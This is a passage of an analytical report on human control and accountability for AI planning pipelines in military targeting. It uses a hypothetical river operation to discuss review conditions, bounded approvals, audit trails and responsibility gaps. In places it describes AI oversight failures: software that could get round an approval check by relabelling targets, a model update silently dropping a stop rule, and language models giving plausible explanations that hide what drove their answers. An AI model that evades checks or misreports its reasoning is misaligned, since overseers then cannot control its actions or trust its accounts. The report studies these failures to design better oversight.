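The river pipeline's planning stage is at level 2, and its replanning stage is at least at level 3. If the execution stage attacks with only the plan's approval, it is at level 4, where most of the required engagement happens before the operation. Annett and Giordano partly compensate for this with mandatory checkpoints, where the software waits for a person once events cross a defined escalation threshold. A new target area full of villagers would be an obvious threshold, but they leave it to others to define the rest.

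*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British government's defence laboratory, uses six dimensions of control from an earlier NATO study team. They are freedom to choose among all possible courses of action, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. The paper also describes "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame.

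To tell an effective review from one in name only, a brigade needs conditions that a review point can fail. Five such conditions follow fairly directly from these two accounts and the failures at Minab, and the brigade could test for all of them in an exercise.

1. Time: the organisers measure how long trained reviewers take to find planted faults in similar plans. If most of them need eight minutes, a review point that allows three fails.
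2. Competence: the reviewer predicts what the software will do in several unfamiliar situations before seeing its output. Someone who is often wrong doesn't understand the system well enough to review it.
3. Evidence: within the time allowed, the reviewer can open the sources behind a claim, see how old they are, and find the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them.
4. Power to refuse: the reviewer can say no without a superior's permission. The organisers have someone refuse a plan, then check that the battery receives nothing and that the software doesn't offer the same plan to another officer.
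5. A safe default: the organisers leave a request unanswered and watch what the software does.

A review point must meet all five conditions. Plenty of time and excellent evidence don't help if the battery fires even when the reviewer refuses. The approval at Minab may well have met the fourth condition, but it probably failed the third.

If nobody answers a request for approval, the system should normally treat it as refused. In Trabucco's example, the drone fired because its operator ran out of time. But leaving the plan unchanged isn't always safe. For example, the software may detect families returning to a village and propose a no-fire zone around it. If nobody answers and the old plan continues, the battery may shell the road they are using. It would be better for restrictions to take effect at once, with a person able to lift them later, while anything that permits more force waits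 for approval. A ship's missile defences are a harder case because holding fire may kill the crew, so the captain has to choose the default before switching the system on.

### Matching control to the situation

In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) propose five patterns of control based on what people can realistically keep in mind.

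| Pattern | How people exercise control | What it demands of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time | An operator directs or supervises the machine as it acts | An accurate picture of the current situation |
| 2. Distributed real-time | A team shares the work, like the crew of a Reaper drone | A complete picture across the team, though each member may have only part of it |
| 3. Prior | A person gives precise instructions, which the machine carries out later | The ability to anticipate every moral risk that could arise |
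| 4. Goal-based | A person sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions |
| 5. Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate when they need to | Justified trust in the machine, which grows over time |

They consider the fifth pattern infeasible for now. Their example of the third is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles for up to two hours looking for a radar with a particular signature, then attacks it without further human approval. They count this as human control because the instructions are specific, the user has to predict only two hours ahead, and the Harpy isn't meant for places as unpredictable as cities. They contrast it with a drone instructed to film a village along a route that avoids the sacred buildings. If the drone encounters an unforeseen funeral procession, the operator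 may have lost control even though the drone is following its instructions perfectly.

A commander who approves the river plan and then leaves is using the fourth pattern on a public road, for 24 times as long as the Harpy can circle. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise using the higher patterns only for a compelling reason, such as a very fast tempo, radio silence, poor communications or too many machines to supervise. Unpredictable and risky tasks suit the lower patterns. The brigade receives live video from the road, so the first or second pattern seems right for its attacks on trucks. The planning stage can still work from a goal, because a pipeline can use different patterns at different stages.

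The TNO patterns also conflict with the part of Annett and Giordano's definition that accepts control through design. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that even if an operator trusts the manufacturer and the certifying agency to have built a weapon that behaves morally, these bodies can't have made the moral decision either, because they are too far from the event and don't know its specifics. This seems right for the ferry. An engineer who decides that the replanning stage may add target areas hasn't decided to shell this landing with these villagers on it.

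A NATO research group sets out a broader framework in *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), which NATO's Science and Technology Organization released in January 2026. The framework classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether they control the system directly or indirectly. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group also presents 17 possible methods and a "holistic bowtie model", which links human-machine systems, organisations and societies with larger systems such as Earth and space.

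In the river example, the design of an officer's screen would belong to the first level, the number of officers on shift to the second, and public rules about the use of force to the third. The levels depend on each other, since a well-designed screen is no use if nobody is on shift to look at it. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the methods range from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and organisational training. The group stresses that no solution is universal, so a brigade would still have to choose its own review points.

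### Directives written in advance

When people can't supervise a system as it acts, how they prepare matters a great deal. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that a commander first write an "advance control directive". It is modeled on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

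The commander would prepare the directive with legal advisers, simulation experts, decision scientists and people who know the technology and the operation. They would work through scenarios in simulation, slowing down fast events so that they could examine each decision, and speeding up slow ones so that they stayed alert. The directive would then set out:

- what the system can do, and the conditions in which it works;
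- the missions and parameters that the commander authorises;
- the legal obligations, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which functions;
- safety procedures, the handling of damaged machines, and the records the system must keep.

In the field, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios and background data in the directive. The commander would receive the system's record when communications resumed.

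Devitt emphasizes how the commander reaches the decision. In medicine, a directive carries more legal force if the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with experts. Similarly, a commander who signs with partial information can't take full moral responsibility for what follows. A signature after a ten-minute briefing at the river should count for less than one after a rehearsal that included the ferry.

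Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison also raises the main objection. Much evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and the conversations rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a person, can't change its mind about the agreement or deviate from the authorised actions. That is true of a geofence but doubtful for a language model, which has to interpret the directive.

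### Approval gates and encoded authority

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for Brazil's armed forces in which a coordinating agent divides a request among specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. A person must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. The software can suggest countermeasures but can't carry out an attack.

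How much the agents may do alone depends on the setting. In administrative work they can freely query and compile non-sensitive data. At the strategic level they produce only analyses and scenarios. At the operational level they may propose courses of action, which the commander must approve. At the tactical level they issue alerts and suggestions, and a person directly controls anything that affects weapons.

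This gate would have stopped the ferry plan before it reached the battery. Braga and colleagues also require a chain of evidence behind each recommendation, which would help the reviewer. But a wrong label can have a clear chain of evidence leading back to an outdated database. Another safeguard continuously checks whether the agents' actions still match the authorised objective and flags any drift for a person. It might have missed the switch to the ferry, because the objective of stopping supplies hadn't changed.

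Annett and Giordano want to rely less on separate approvals. In their model, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), the software contains the commander's authority as constraints and weights that shape every decision. They describe an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how quickly something changes. The commander's intent and policy limits belong to the low frequencies, and rapid reactions to events belong to the high ones. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions, somewhat like a stereo equaliser that turns the treble down and leaves the bass alone. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives the system's resulting behaviour, S(f).

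This seems hard to calculate for a real plan, because a decision to shell a ferry has no obvious frequency. The Breaking Defense article also uses S(f) to mean both the resulting behaviour and the supervisory constraints.

Weights have a more practical problem, which is that they allow trade-offs. Suppose the software gives a plan one point for each truck it expects to destroy and subtracts five for each civilian it expects to kill. A plan that destroys 12 trucks and kills two civilians scores

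12 − (5 × 2) = 2

The score is positive, so the plan could go ahead. Whoever chose the number five has decided how many trucks a civilian's life is worth, perhaps without realizing it. A firm constraint, such as a ban on firing at the ferry, applies no matter how many trucks are at stake.

SYNTHComm allows both constraints and weights, and the version in "Losing the Loop" also includes mandatory checkpoints. The two versions are compatible if the encoded limits determine when the software must stop for human review.

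No test has yet shown that any of these proposals helps reviewers catch more bad plans. Annett and Giordano report no trial of SYNTHComm, and Devitt offers only a method. Braga and colleagues leave both a prototype and a simulated joint exercise to future work. The TNO patterns are conceptual, and van Diggelen and colleagues want more research on how to design for foresight and assess it. Two pieces of work come closest to trials. Hans and colleagues automated two blocks, which addressed whether software can write the material, and a case study in the 2023 TNO chapter involved military users in exploring possible designs for a search-and-rescue team of soldiers and robots. Some parts of the proposals have better support, notably the plain stop label that worked in the office experiments by Sun and colleagues.

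### A bounded approval for the river crossing

A brigade could combine the most practical parts of these proposals in a bounded approval, which authorises a plan only within stated limits of purpose, area, time, targets and permitted changes. Boardman and McNeish similarly suggest that commanders limit when and where a system operates and how it behaves, and set criteria for aborting. For the river operation, which starts at 14:00, the commander might approve the following.

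| Limit | What the commander approves |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Delay enemy military supplies until the friendly reinforcements arrive; the approval ends when they do |
| Area | Attacks on the approach road only, and drone flights inside a marked box around it; the software measures both from the original map |
| Expiry | 20:00, unless the commander or a named deputy renews it |
| Targets | Trucks with visible enemy military markings; an officer with engagement authority approves each attack |
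| Protected objects | Both bridges, the clinic and 300 metres around it, the ferry and its landing, and anyone who appears to be a civilian |
| Permitted changes | Drone routes inside the box, as long as one drone keeps watching the road |
| Facts relied on | The villages along the road are empty; if anyone reports people there, firing stops until the commander decides |

The six-hour limit follows the reasoning behind the Harpy's two hours. A commander can probably predict an afternoon's traffic on this road but not two days of it. Covering 48 hours takes eight approvals of 15 minutes each, or two hours of work, which the commander and a deputy can share.

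The software may make a change by itself only if the change satisfies every line of the approval. If the software can't tell whether the change satisfies a line, it must treat that line as not satisfied.

At 15:10, low cloud hides part of the road, and the replanning stage proposes sending one drone round a hill. The new route stays inside the box, serves the same purpose and adds no target, and the other drone can still see the road, so the change proceeds without anyone's approval. If the other drone had been away recharging, the same route would have broken the condition on permitted changes and gone to an officer.

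At 16:40, three civilian fuel lorries appear on the road. An intercepted message suggests they are carrying fuel for the enemy army. Stopping them would serve the plan's purpose, and they are inside its area, but they have no military markings, so they are a new type of target. The software holds fire, keeps a drone on them and sends the commander the message, its translation and the pictures. The officer who approves individual attacks can't decide this alone, because attacking the lorries would change the plan. The commander can consult the legal adviser and then refuse, approve an attack on these lorries, or rewrite the plan's line on targets.

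This check works only if the software can't get round it by relabelling targets. If the approval had said "military supplies", the classifier might have counted the lorries as military because of the message, and no new type of target would have shown up. An officer can, however, check visible markings in the picture. The ferry is an easier case because attacking the landing when the supplies move there at 09:00 the next day would break the limits on area, targets and protected objects. The attack would therefore go to the commander however confident the software was.

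At 19:30, the software sends a request to renew the approval. The commander is travelling and out of contact, and the deputy doesn't see the request. At 20:00, four marked military trucks are three minutes from a bridge, and the officer with engagement authority is ready to approve the attack. But the approval has expired, so ordinary code blocks the order to fire. The drones keep watching while the trucks cross. The missed attack is a real loss, and the brigade accepted that risk when it chose this default. It could reduce the risk by naming a second deputy.

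The deputy answers at 20:12. Renewing the approval should require the deputy to check whether the reasons for it still hold, not just press a button. The deputy should see every change since 14:00, the results so far, and the latest evidence on whether the villages are still empty.

The river approval would need one more line if the battery belonged to an ally, whose government might require human approval in cases where the brigade's did not. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) proposes that, before fielding a shared system, each state declare its threshold for permitting a lethal action in machine-readable form. The river approval could then include both thresholds, and the software could apply the stricter one.

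### Speed, rubber stamps and the unforeseen

Annett and Giordano object that human approval of every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed and scale that make AI attractive. They are right about the brigade with 120 changes an hour, where two reviewers who split the work get one minute for each change. A bounded approval reduces the number of changes they have to review. If 95% of the changes fall within its limits, the two reviewers get six an hour and have 20 minutes for each. The 95% is a guess, but small adjustments probably make up most changes. In the rescue simulation by Chen and colleagues, the software assigned steps to one group of robots 43 times and reconsidered the overall tasks only 10 times.

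The remaining delay still has consequences, which the brigade can often estimate. If the ferry crosses twice an hour, a 15-minute review lets through at most one boatload of crates. That is a small loss if it gives people time to check who else is on board. A missile heading for a ship leaves no time for such a review, so people have to set tight limits beforehand.

A gate also does not by itself stop reviewers from approving plans without checking them. Braga and colleagues propose measuring how often people override the software and how long they take to approve, which could at least reveal the problem. A low override rate is ambiguous, just as a low number of targets removed before Minab would be, but approval times can be more informative. If a revised plan takes four minutes to read and half the approvals arrive within 20 seconds, the officers giving those approvals are not reading it.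 The brigade can then send them fewer requests, rotate them more often or make them record their own view first. If none of that works, the brigade should stop counting the review as a safeguard and narrow what the software may do without one.

The most difficult objection is that limits set in advance miss what nobody foresaw. If a funeral procession were on the approach road, firing at a military truck beyond it would still be within the limits on area, expiry and targets, and the software might not recognise the mourners as a reason to stop. Limits can also be too rigid. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

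A general rule will catch some situations that nobody predicted. For example, the approval could require all fire to stop when more than 20 people are on foot within 300 metres of the aiming point. The software would only have to count people, not recognise a funeral. That rule would still miss a family inside an old army truck, and the officer who looks at the picture before each attack would have the last chance to notice them.

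The brigade could also let anyone watching, including the drone operators, the battery and the legal adviser, suspend the approval at once, while only the commander or a deputy could restore it. That would bring back some of the protection that a human staff provides. Some pauses would be unnecessary, and trucks would get across the river during them.

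## What must be recorded, and who answers for the result?

Suppose the brigade adopts the bounded approval, and at 17:26 a shell aimed at a military truck injures a family walking beside the approach road. The approval assumed that the villages along the road were empty, and it required firing to stop as soon as anyone reported people there. Somebody has to find out why the firing didn't stop, perhaps months later, after the software has changed and the officers have moved to other posts.

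The investigator will need an audit trail, a protected record of inputs, outputs, changes and approvals from which someone can reconstruct a decision. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that such a trail should link technical facts, such as which model version was running, to the approvals and exceptions that allowed it to run. Organisations often keep these records in different tools. In one of the paper's invented examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank may have to reconstruct what happened from configuration files and email threads.

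### What to record at each handoff

For the river pipeline, each handoff should leave a record of:

- the intent as the commander gave it, beside the version that the stage worked from;
- every data source, with the date when someone last checked it, since a file saved yesterday can contain a label that is ten years old;
- the model and software versions, the model's instructions and its settings;
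- the options that the stage produced but didn't pass on, with their scores;
- every change, what prompted it, and which rule or person allowed it;
- the screen exactly as the reviewer saw it;
- how long the reviewer had it open, and which sources they looked at;
- the decision, who made it, and the authority they used.

Ordinary logs tend to omit the discarded options. *Brain API* (2026), which presents software for choosing and checking the actions of AI agents, compared its own decision record with the log of a conventional policy checker. Such a checker receives one proposal and accepts or rejects it, so it has no information about the alternatives. An auditor could answer all six test questions from the *Brain API* record alone, but only two from the ordinary log. The perfect score is unsurprising because the record's designers also wrote the questions, but the ordinary log does lack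 the discarded options. At the river, an auditor couldn't have learned from that log that the planning stage had ranked felled trees ninth.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that developers log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced a decision.

A record can also list information the software lacked. In a flood-rescue example in *TRACE* (2026), a forecast gives a proposal a success value of 0.92, but the same record shows that conditions are far outside those the forecasting model can handle. The software therefore holds the action and records that a current view of the route is missing and that sending a drone would provide it. A similar entry at the river might read "no report on the villages since 06:00".

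### A sample record

The table shows the entries about the villages. A full record would have similar entries for every other limit.

| Time | Stage or person | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Patrol | No people seen in the villages |
| 14:00 | Commander | The villages are empty; if anyone reports people there, firing stops until the commander decides |
| 14:01 | Interpret intent | Fact: villages empty at 06:00. Rule: any report of people stops firing |
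| 14:02 | Write plan | Copies the fact and the rule |
| 14:04 | Assign tasks, version 4.2, installed at 13:30 | Tells the battery "villages clear"; no rule |
| 16:50 | Liaison officer | An aid agency calls to say that families are returning to the second village |
| 17:25 | Screen shown to the officer with engagement authority | A truck with enemy markings, and "villages clear", with no date |
| 17:25 | The same officer | Approves after 11 seconds, using authority that the commander delegated until 20:00 |
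| 17:26 | Battery | Destroys the truck and injures a family |

An investigator who compares neighbouring rows can see that the limit disappeared at 14:04. The tasking stage kept the fact but dropped its date and the rule for what to do if the fact stopped being true. When the aid agency called, nothing connected the call to the battery.

The version number suggests that the update from 4.1 to 4.2 may have caused the model to drop the rule. To check, the investigator could give the 14:02 plan to both versions, perhaps 50 times each, since a language model may answer differently each time. If 4.1 drops the rule once and 4.2 drops it 20 times, the update is probably the cause. If both drop it about equally often, the fault predates the update and the brigade's rehearsals missed it.

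A less detailed log would contain only the 14:00 approval, the truck's position and markings, and the officer's decision. Every entry would look correct, and the investigator would probably conclude that the officer should have been more careful.

### Lineage, tamper-evidence and rules written as code

The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* sets out problems for companies to help solve, including many of these needs. One of its principles, "Assume automation; prove trust", calls for explainable systems, policy written as code and immutable audit trails. Another calls for metadata and lineage. The book also asks suppliers how to present "an assured and auditable record of the digital decision chain". It calls for evidence about system updates to be kept for later scrutiny, but doesn't specify who would scrutinise it. These are requests, so they don't show that the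 ministry already has such records.

Data lineage is the history of a piece of information, including its source and every step that changed it. *Data and Decision Traceability for the Welder's Arc* (2025) describes how a prototype battle management system collects it. The system's programs send messages over a shared channel instead of calling one another directly, and each message includes its origin and the process that produced it. An investigator can trace any output to its immediate inputs, then to the inputs of those, and so on. This works only if all communication between programs goes through the channel. If the tasking stage had a private connection to the battery, the record would lack the messages between them, which the river investigator needs to see.

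Lineage can also help during an operation. *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) describes an allied control system that let one operator supervise more than a dozen vehicles. Changing one fact could alter the map, the limits on the vehicles and the available tasks, so the designers added software that tracked these dependencies. At the river, the same method could have traced every approval that relied on the patrol's report, and the 16:50 call could then have suspended the battery's permission to fire.

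A log also needs protection from later editing. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint includes the previous one:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(text of entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Anyone who deletes the aid agency's call must recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the deletion. Someone who controls the whole log can do that, so the brigade should send the latest fingerprint every few minutes to an office outside its command. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, notes that a classic design of this type protects entries made before a break-in but can't stop an intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones afterwards. "Immutable" is therefore too strong a word for most such logs. A hash chain also preserves any entry that was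 false when it was recorded.

The Challenge Book also asks how to keep a common time reference across the web. A clock error could decide an inquiry. If the liaison officer's clock ran 40 minutes fast, the call about the families would appear to have come after the attack. The book assumes units will lose their connections, store data and forward it later. Each entry therefore needs two times, one for when somebody wrote it and one for when it reached everyone else.

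Policy as code means writing a rule so that a program can check it without interpreting any prose. For the battery, the rule might be:

allow fire only if the time is before 20:00, *and* the target is inside the approved area, *and* there is no unanswered report of people in the villages

The log can store the version of the rule and the answer to each part. But somebody must connect the third part to every place where such a report might arrive, including the liaison officer's notebook. Otherwise, the program finds no report and the log shows that the attack passed every check.

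### What a complete log can't explain

Even a complete log may leave the cause of an outcome unclear. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial chain of four steps. Step 2 retrieves a piece of information, and step 4 follows it 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The result depends equally on these two steps, and steps 1 and 3 have no effect on it.

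A natural way to measure a step's influence is to change its output, rerun the rest of the chain, and see how the result changes. When Mahale reran the later steps with fresh randomness, the useless step 1 appeared exactly as influential as the decisive step 2, because rerunning the chain from step 1 also redraws step 2. Reusing the original random draws gave both useless steps a score of zero. But in about one run in ten, the decisive step also scored zero, because its direct effect and its effect through step 4 cancelled out.

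Mahale also compared two methods of finding the responsible step, and they gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs. The first method identifies the point at which the result became fixed, and its answer was always step 4. The second identifies the step whose own output made the most difference, and its answer was usually step 2. In the river inquiry, the first method might identify the officer's approval and the second the tasking stage. Both answers are defensible, so the investigator should decide which kind of step matters before running either method.

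Such reruns need a record of the original random draws. Even with that record, a rerun may not reproduce the output exactly, because a server handles requests in groups and the other requests in a group can slightly affect the calculation. Mahale's results come from a constructed chain, and the planned test on a live system hasn't taken place.

Having the model write down its reasons doesn't avoid these problems, because the explanation is another output and can be wrong about what produced the first. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in language models' prompts so that the correct answer was always option A. The models often moved towards A on the next question and gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the pattern. For machine-learning systems, Solozobov's format records who authorised the use of an output and under what conditions, and is not presented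 as a record of the model's reasoning.

The log can't show what the officer was thinking either. Approving in 11 seconds suggests that the officer didn't check the villages, but taking four minutes wouldn't prove that they did, since they might have been on the phone. The record is more informative if it shows that the officer opened the patrol's report, noticed its age and asked for a newer one. The US document *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommended capturing details of how people and AI interact, so that failures could lead to improvement and redress.

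### Engagement authority and command responsibility

The last item in the record, the authority used, depends on decisions the commander makes before any target appears. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, explains that a US joint force commander begins the targeting cycle by setting priorities and the criteria for designating urgent targets. Commanders can then delegate authority to engage targets within those limits.

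Like a bounded approval, a delegation should state its targets, area and expiry. It should also name the person who receives the authority and specify whether they may pass it on. The river officer's authority doesn't cover the ferry, even if a new plan and an approval request appear on the officer's screen.

Software can't hold engagement authority in any useful sense, because nobody can question it about its reasons or discipline it. The Challenge Book is careless on this point in one list of requirements, which is awkward in a document for suppliers. It says that humans must stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". The intended meaning is presumably that the AI should do the augmenting, but as written, the humans don't take the decisions.

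Armies hold commanders responsible for what their units do, including what subordinates do with delegated powers. Under the narrower criminal-law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

That doctrine assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, which software can't do. The river commander would therefore answer mainly for their own choices, such as using the pipeline and allowing an untested update half an hour before the operation. Good records also affect what a commander should have known. A commander who receives a weekly report showing that half the approvals take less than 15 seconds can't plausibly claim not to have known about rubber-stamping, so some commanders may prefer not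 to receive the report.

### One commander or an owner for each stage

A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to it. Victims and investigators would always have a named person to hold responsible, and nobody could shift the blame to the algorithm. The commander would also have a strong reason to learn how the pipeline works.

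The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the system. For the river, that might be a general several levels above the brigade who has never heard of the clinic. The bill also requires the commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force, which becomes difficult when targets are processed quickly. In a sworn declaration quoted in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief described using 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran war, an average of about one target every three minutes. RUSI quotes a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. No single person can judge each target at that rate, so the accountable commander would in effect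 be answering for the process.

Naming an owner for each stage puts responsibility closer to the people who understand the software. The owner of the tasking stage, for example, knows what changed in version 4.2. But it leaves nobody responsible for the handoffs between stages. If a rule fails to reach the battery, the tasking owner could truthfully say that the stage received a valid plan and produced valid orders, and the battery's owner could say that no rule arrived. Ojewale and colleagues point out that failures in AI supply chains tend to appear where organisations and subsystems meet.

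The two arrangements work better together, provided that someone is also responsible for the connections. The *Singapore Consensus* similarly makes whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent across all of them. At the river, the brigade could divide responsibility as follows.

| Person | Answers for | Power over the pipeline |
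|---|---|---|
| Commander | Using the pipeline, setting its limits, and providing enough time and staff for review | Approves plans, and restarts firing after a suspension |
| Owner of a stage | The stage's version, tests and known faults | Takes the stage out of service |
| Owner of the connections | Whether every limit that leaves one stage reaches the next | Blocks an update or a handoff until a test passes |
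| Officer with engagement authority | Each attack, given what the officer could reasonably see and check | Refuses or delays an attack |
| Anyone watching the operation | Reporting what they notice | Suspends firing |

In the 17:26 attack, the owner of the connections would have to explain why no test checked that the stop rule reached the battery. The tasking stage's owner would answer for installing version 4.2 without testing it properly, and the commander for allowing it into a live operation. The officer might still deserve some blame for accepting "villages clear" without a date, but much less than someone reading only the sparse log would think.

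### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers think that assigning responsibility to named people cannot solve the problem, however it is done. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that a learning machine can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control. Since people are usually held responsible only for what they can control, it may be unjust to hold anyone responsible for such behaviour. He called this a responsibility gap.

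Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, where he considered who could answer for a war crime by a highly autonomous machine. If the programmers warned of its limits, they aren't responsible when it makes a choice they neither intended nor could foresee. Blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous, because the commander's orders don't determine what it chooses. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow thinks that in a just war someone must be able to be held responsible for each death, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

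The usual reply is that commanders and institutions decide whether to use the system, where, and with what limits. An army that sends an unpredictable weapon onto a public road has chosen that risk, even if it couldn't foresee whom the weapon would hurt. Marcus Schulzke similarly argued in 2013 that developers and the military chain of command can share responsibility because both set the conditions in which the machine acts.

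This reply works well for the river attack, where people could have tested the update and connected the liaison officer's reports, and for Minab, where people left an old label in place and bypassed warnings. It works less well when everyone has tested carefully and set tight limits but still gets a result that no reasonable person would have expected. People may then be responsible for accepting a small risk, which is a lesser wrong than choosing to kill someone. Institutional responsibility covers part of the gap, because the state can still investigate and compensate the victims, but a family that wants to know who decided on the death may not get an answer.

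### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

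One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had believed their instruments.

The officer at the river is in a similar position. "Villages clear" was based on a patrol that had seen nobody more than 11 hours earlier, but the screen didn't show that. Official assurances about human control can make such blame more likely. KTVZ, in a CNN report on AI in warfare, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI doesn't make lethal ones. If that fully describes how strikes are decided, the last human who approved a bad strike must be at fault.

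The designated commander in the Senate bill could become a crumple zone, held accountable for a system without having much control over it. A general might have to answer for software that a contractor won't explain and that political leaders ordered into service. That arrangement would fail the ability-and-authority condition that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. The bill partly addresses the problem by requiring training and systems that the relevant personnel can audit. A fair inquiry would also examine the people who bought the system and set the pace of the operation, as well as those who used it.

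### Secrecy, contractors and access

The people who investigate a strike may not control the records they need. Just Security reports that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to workflows in Palantir's Maven system. An inquiry into a target developed through those workflows might need instructions and outputs from xAI, lineage records from Palantir, and approvals from the military. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that licences, contracts and the role of private developers create new problems for accountability. A company might retire the relevant model version before the inquiry begins, or treat its settings as a trade secret. The armed force has to settle model retention and access to settings in the contract, because it has little leverage after a strike.

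It also needs staff who know what to ask for. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* cites a parliamentary inquiry's finding that AI expertise had limited reach in British defence purchasing, so buyers may be unable to apply the government's own assurance requirements. Another weakness concerns the last row of the sample record. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If nobody records that the shell injured a family, an investigation won't begin, even if the earlier entries are complete.

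Much of the material will be secret, often for good reasons. A record of the river operation would reveal what the drones can see and how the classifier recognises a truck. But secrecy can also keep overseers from learning basic facts. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he didn't have enough detail to know whether a person always took part in approving strikes, and that he wasn't seeking more (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*).

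The brigade could give the log's latest fingerprint to a court or a parliamentary office every day without disclosing any of the log's contents. Years later, an investigator with security clearance could use a fingerprint to check that the brigade hadn't altered the entries made before that fingerprint was taken. The investigator would still need the right to open the log, interview the officers and test the old software, as well as enough independence to publish an unwelcome conclusion. This work would also need funding. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to the defence secretary that a May 2026 inspector general's report revealed that the administration had defunded and impeded the Pentagon's work on protecting civilians.

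### Do records improve conduct?

None of the proposals for audit trails includes evidence that the trails improve people's decisions. *Brain API* tested whether a record could be used to answer questions, and Mahale tested methods of finding causes. The best evidence on behaviour comes from other settings.

In a 2000 follow-up to their cockpit experiment, Linda Skitka and her colleagues told some participants that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. This supports holding officers accountable for whether they were right. Targets for how many decisions they approve would give them a different incentive.

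Trials of police body cameras have produced mixed evidence on whether recording changes behavior. In Rialto, California, officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. A much larger trial in Washington, DC, which randomly assigned cameras among more than 2,000 officers, found no detectable effect on force or complaints. Recording everything may change little if officers don't expect anyone to review the recordings, and a planning pipeline will produce far more material than anyone can read. The brigade could have inspectors examine a random 2% of approvals every week, so that every officer knows a careless approval might be checked.

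Fear of blame can also make people report less honestly. A second U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would create an incident repository modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include near misses, and cases where AI selected a target against the commander's intent even if no attack followed. A separate provision would protect operators from reprisal for reporting concerns. American pilots report their own mistakes partly because the aviation system offers confidentiality and some protection from penalties. With similar protections, an officer who noticed version 4.2 dropping a rule in an exercise would be more likely to report it, and the brigade could withdraw the update before using it near a village.

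## What do current laws and policies require?

An armed force can ignore the review points and records described so far unless a law or policy requires them. Most existing rules concern weapons or attacks, and few were written with planning software in mind. A rule might cover that software, the weapon used to carry out the plan, or the connection between them, and it might be binding or voluntary.

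### Duties in attack

The most important binding rules come from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, sets out three duties that apply to every attack.

- Distinction: forces may attack fighters and military objectives, but not civilian objects, and not civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting.
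- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
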